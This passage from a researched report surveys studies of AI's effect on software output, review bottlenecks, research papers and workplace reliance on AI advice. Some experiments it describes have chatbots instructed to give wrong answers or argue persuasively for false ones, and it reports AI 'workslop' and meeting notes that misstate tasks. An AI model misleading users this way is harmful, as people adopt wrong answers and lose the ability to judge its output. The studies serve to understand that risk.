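| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The researchers estimated how much of the rise came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting it, then adjusting for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect is a 25% increase (1.5/1.2 = 1.25). Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. Estimates of the average effect of adoption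 ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

Pull requests grew larger, which suggests the developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features both increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so the extra pull requests were not mainly routine changes. The developers also worked slightly more, 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

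The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. This suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but it is little evidence about subtle ones, because somebody has to notice a problem before undoing it, and people were looking at less of the code. Duplicated or confusing code can also stay in a program for years before it causes trouble. He et al. therefore conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they note that none of their checks measures what the extra code accomplished.

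Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. The tacit-knowledge theory would explain this well, because much of what developers know about an old program may never have been written down. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study's data can't separate these two explanations.

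### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed software further towards its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone:

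| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at every step, from a 180% rise in commits to a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. A simplified version with equal weights is

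output = (½ × *x*⁻³ + ½ × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the amount of code coming in, *h* is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. The exponents follow from the researchers' estimate of how poorly AI's output can replace human effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If *x* rises to 2.8 and *h* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both would double the output.

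### Why releases rose so much less

The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe appeared at He's company. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The company kept up largely by automating more of the reviewing.

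Elsewhere, people seem to skip review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own any of the code got their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Review can't have delayed these changes for long, though someone may still have had to decide when the whole program was ready to release.

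Another explanation is that much of the extra code has little value. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown in most of them, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. A larger share of new apps also failed to find a modest audience. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects are receiving more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their core developers' time.

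Delay could produce the same pattern, since a good app may need more than three months to find its users. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish low quality from slow discovery with their data. Delay could also affect releases if developers have not yet reorganised their work around new agents. But the pattern was similar for autocomplete, an older tool, where commits rose 36% and releases rose 10%, so the novelty of agents can't be the whole explanation.

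Part of the gap may exist because the researchers count releases. If a team publishes a new version every month and starts putting twice as many improvements into each one, its output doubles but its number of releases stays the same. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, including much of the code at places like Anthropic.

The bottleneck explanation has the most direct support, but low-value code probably contributes too. The two reinforce each other because reviewers have to read bad code before they can reject it. Neither explanation is evidence that models would be bad at the later stages, because people still make most decisions about what to release, and a human stage can slow everything down whether or not a model could do it better.

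### Less time to concentrate

Reviewing AI's output may also break up the working day. The 9% drop in focused time that Newport cites from ActivTrak would be about 22 minutes a day for someone who used to have four focused hours.

ActivTrak's data include a comparison group, which most usage records lack. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and people whose jobs were becoming busier may have been more likely to adopt them. Part of the measured loss of focus could also come from how the software counts interruptions. If it counts a switch to a chatbot as one, a worker who asks an AI about a hard problem and returns to it a minute later will appear less focused. A real loss of focus could have several causes, including supervising agents or repairing "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the hard part to the recipient. Activity logs don't show which of these was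 the cause, or whether people made worse decisions as a result.

### Papers that their authors may not understand

Review is a bottleneck in research too. On October 7, 2026, the day after releasing a large batch of mathematical results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The Rundown AI reports that the company revised 14 others the same day. The withdrawals were a small share of the hundreds of results, but someone had to find the error before OpenAI could withdraw them.

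STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Every paper needs a video of one of its authors explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

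The video is the most unusual requirement. A long, correct proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, because it was very hard to write one otherwise. If a model can write the proof, the paper may be just as correct and useful, but it is much weaker evidence of the author's understanding. A video helps only partly, since an author could learn a script that a model wrote. Live questions would be a better test. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a related proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty ask committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with earlier works, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

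In November, the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. The limit of five papers per author should have held the number down, so AI is a likely cause of the increase. But the count doesn't measure how many authors failed to understand their papers, because researchers who understand their work can also write more papers with AI's help. A committee that saw only the text might be unable to tell the two groups apart.

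## Experiments and surveys on people who rely on AI output

A model's mistake does little harm if the user notices it in time. But checking the content takes time and knowledge, so people often judge the work by how it looks, which fails when a wrong answer is as well written as a right one.

### Consultants with GPT-4

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short course on using it.

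About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, from first ideas to a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 was good at such work. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders gave their answers an average of 5.7 to 5.9 points out of 10, compared with 4.4 for answers written without AI.

The others had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless it had a lot of guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

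| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The graders who marked coherence did not know which brand was right. Consultants who used AI got higher marks for coherence, even when they chose the wrong brand. The course seems to have made things worse, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

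Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose this single case because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the drop in correct answers doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The researchers expected new models to master tasks it couldn't do, and the review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that AI has since passed documented expert performance on a broad range of well-specified tasks. A current model might well solve the brand case. But Surge AI's assignment about the silo company has a similar trap, and the best model passed only about a tenth of its attempts on the benchmark that includes it.

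### Right and wrong advice at random

In a newer kind of experiment, researchers control whether the AI's answers are right, so the results depend less on what a particular model can do. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted a test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

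The 1,372 participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people without AI answered about 46% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. People who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. Anyone can check the price of the ball by adding two numbers, but this only helps people who do it.

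Using the chatbot could still be a good bet. If it is right with probability *a*, access to it changes accuracy by

25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15 percentage points,

which is a gain whenever *a* is above 37.5%. This assumes that people follow the advice equally often however accurate it is, and that a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains. A missed tax deadline can cost far more.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), people overrode wrong advice much more often when they earned money for correct answers and immediately learned whether they were right, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

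Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. Psychology students discussed questions about science and logic with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the third of their four experiments, the assistant was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. It then argued against an answer that the student had got right and was about 95% sure of. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer:

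| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students learned whether to trust the assistant when they received feedback. Without feedback, four wrong answers did not reduce their trust, and the 10-point difference in the second row could be due to chance.

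The assistant's arguments had a large effect beyond that of its answer alone. When it stated the wrong answer without giving reasons, 17% of students switched, compared with 42% after a conversation.

Students had some ability to spot falsehoods. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, when the assistant disagreed with them on questions they already felt sure about, 84% accepted its answer if it was true and 57% if it was false. On questions where they felt unsure, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones, and people mostly ask AI about things they don't know.

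GPT-4.5 had instructions to persuade, and an ordinary assistant may not defend its mistakes as hard. But the result on feedback matters for deep work, because when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was right, it is hard to train a model on the task and hard for users to learn when to distrust the model.

People also seem to learn little from the kind of mistake an AI tool makes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that whether a tool's errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to how much people relied on it.

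### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit they don't know an answer when they can ask an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and they chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Monica drives a Toyota Aygo, but the model answered a Fiat 500.

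In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved from it. The figures were then 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". This is the scoring rule that Kalai's team proposed for models, with a threshold of 50%, so answering pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong.

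| Experiment | Money at stake? | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: rule explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth: reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth: reminders, and advice appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
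| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people with AI were correct about a third as often as people without it (9.2% against 27.5% over the three experiments), so they must have given up many answers they would otherwise have got right. AI also made people much more confident. The researchers measured confidence only in the third experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 without money at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 with money.

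In the fourth experiment, people were more careful with the AI when money was at stake. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, got more answers right and admitted ignorance more often. But this effect was small compared with that of the AI itself. Under the payment rule, the average person without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and the average person with AI about 36 cents.

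The researchers didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere. If money had improved results mainly because people used a search engine, it should also have helped people without AI, but in the last two experiments it didn't. It is more likely that people with money at stake ignored the AI's advice more often and relied on their own memory.

The advice was wrong by design, so reliable answers can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know." But they didn't know the advice was wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's car but often got the others right. Someone used to models like these had good reason to expect a correct answer, and confidence of about 76 would suit an adviser that is right three times out of four.

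People in these experiments seldom noticed when a particular answer didn't deserve their trust, but this doesn't show that people trust AI too much in general. The accuracy figures also don't describe ordinary use, where replacing "I don't know" with a good model's answer would usually help. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right makes people less willing to admit ignorance to the same degree as the advice in the experiments did.

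People don't always follow AI advisers so readily. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people made too little use of advice from seven AI advisers. The film questions may have encouraged people to defer because most had only a faint memory to compare with the AI's answer.

### Workslop

At work, someone other than the AI's user often has to find the mistakes. In September 2025, Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University introduced the word *workslop*. They wrote in *Harvard Business Review*, in a passage Willison quotes, that this polished AI output "shifts the burden of the work downstream" to a recipient who has to interpret, correct or redo it.

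BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports a survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. In the previous month, 40% had received workslop, and each incident took about two hours to sort out. The company put the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 people. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop (4,000 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million). Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $75 a month per person.

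Even that is probably too high. BetterUp also reports that people spent an average of 1 hour 51 minutes on each incident, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If using AI saved the sender nearly all the time the work would have taken, the company lost only a little more than 20 minutes. The rest of the work moved from one employee to another, which is unfair to the recipient but isn't lost productivity.

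These figures all rely on what respondents believed and remembered. Jason Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, quotes the question, which asked about unhelpful or low-quality work "that you believe is AI-generated". A respondent would therefore count a dull memo that a colleague wrote unaided if they thought AI had written it, and would miss an AI memo that was wrong but convincing. About 10% of respondents said they saw a colleague as more creative, capable and trustworthy after receiving workslop from them, which suggests that some hadn't read the questions carefully.

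Jason Collins also objects that the survey has no comparison. Colleagues sent each other bad work before AI, and someone who sends careless AI memos might have written careless memos anyway. The survey didn't cover good work done with AI either, so it can't show whether AI saves or wastes time overall.

The preprint *Workslop* reports a survey of 962 US desk workers. 38% said they had received workslop, and they lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, while 52.7% admitted to sending some. The admissions of sending it are better evidence than the complaints about receiving it, because people have little reason to exaggerate how much bad work they send. More people reported sending workslop than receiving it, so some of it may go unnoticed, although senders could also be sending it to the same few colleagues or to clients.

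Many senders probably don't notice the problems. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes a global survey in which 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised in October 2025 for AI-generated errors in a report that had cost the Australian government A$440,000.

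### Polish as a sign of care

A well-made document used to take effort, so readers could treat its quality as a sign that the author had thought about the subject. jsbarretto (2026), in *Most intellectual labour is proof of work*, argues that many reports and bids existed mainly to provide that sign. Managers often can't judge an expert's reasoning, so they judged the document instead. Now that a model can produce a passable document on any subject, readers can no longer infer from its quality that anyone thought about the subject. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, likewise list superficial competence and very little effort among the typical features of AI "slop".

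One objection is that polish was never a good sign of quality. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees were producing poor memos and presentations long before AI, and calls consulting "ground zero for the overwrought slide deck".

How much readers have lost depends on how good the signal was. Suppose that half of all memos are careful work:

| | Careful memos that look polished | Careless memos that look polished | Chance that a polished memo is careful |
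|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, if polish was a good signal | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Before AI, if it was a poor signal | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| With AI | 95% | 90% | 51% |

Polish is nearly useless in the last row, whichever side is right about the past. The numbers in that row are invented, but the consultant experiment provides some real evidence. Among consultants who worked without AI, correct recommendations averaged 5.95 for coherence and incorrect ones 5.33. Individual scores typically varied by about 2 points, and only about 20 of these consultants were wrong, so this small difference could be due to chance. This supports the objection about correctness. It is weaker evidence about care, because the consultants' bonuses could depend on their performance, so few of them can have been careless.

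AI appears to have made coherence a misleading guide to correctness in that experiment. The paper's estimates imply that wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 6.8 to 7.1 for coherence, higher than right ones written without it. The margin of error is wide, but a client who chose the more coherent of two such memos could easily have picked the wrong brand.

Readers can't simply trust rough writing instead. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, describes people who remove telltale phrases from AI text and add deliberate errors to make it look human. This takes considerable effort but doesn't make the content more accurate.

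The study also describes the experience of a project lead at a software company, who said that AI meeting notes left out assigned tasks and listed passing remarks as new ones. Some colleagues were paying less attention in meetings because they expected to read the notes afterwards, so fewer of them could tell that the notes were wrong.
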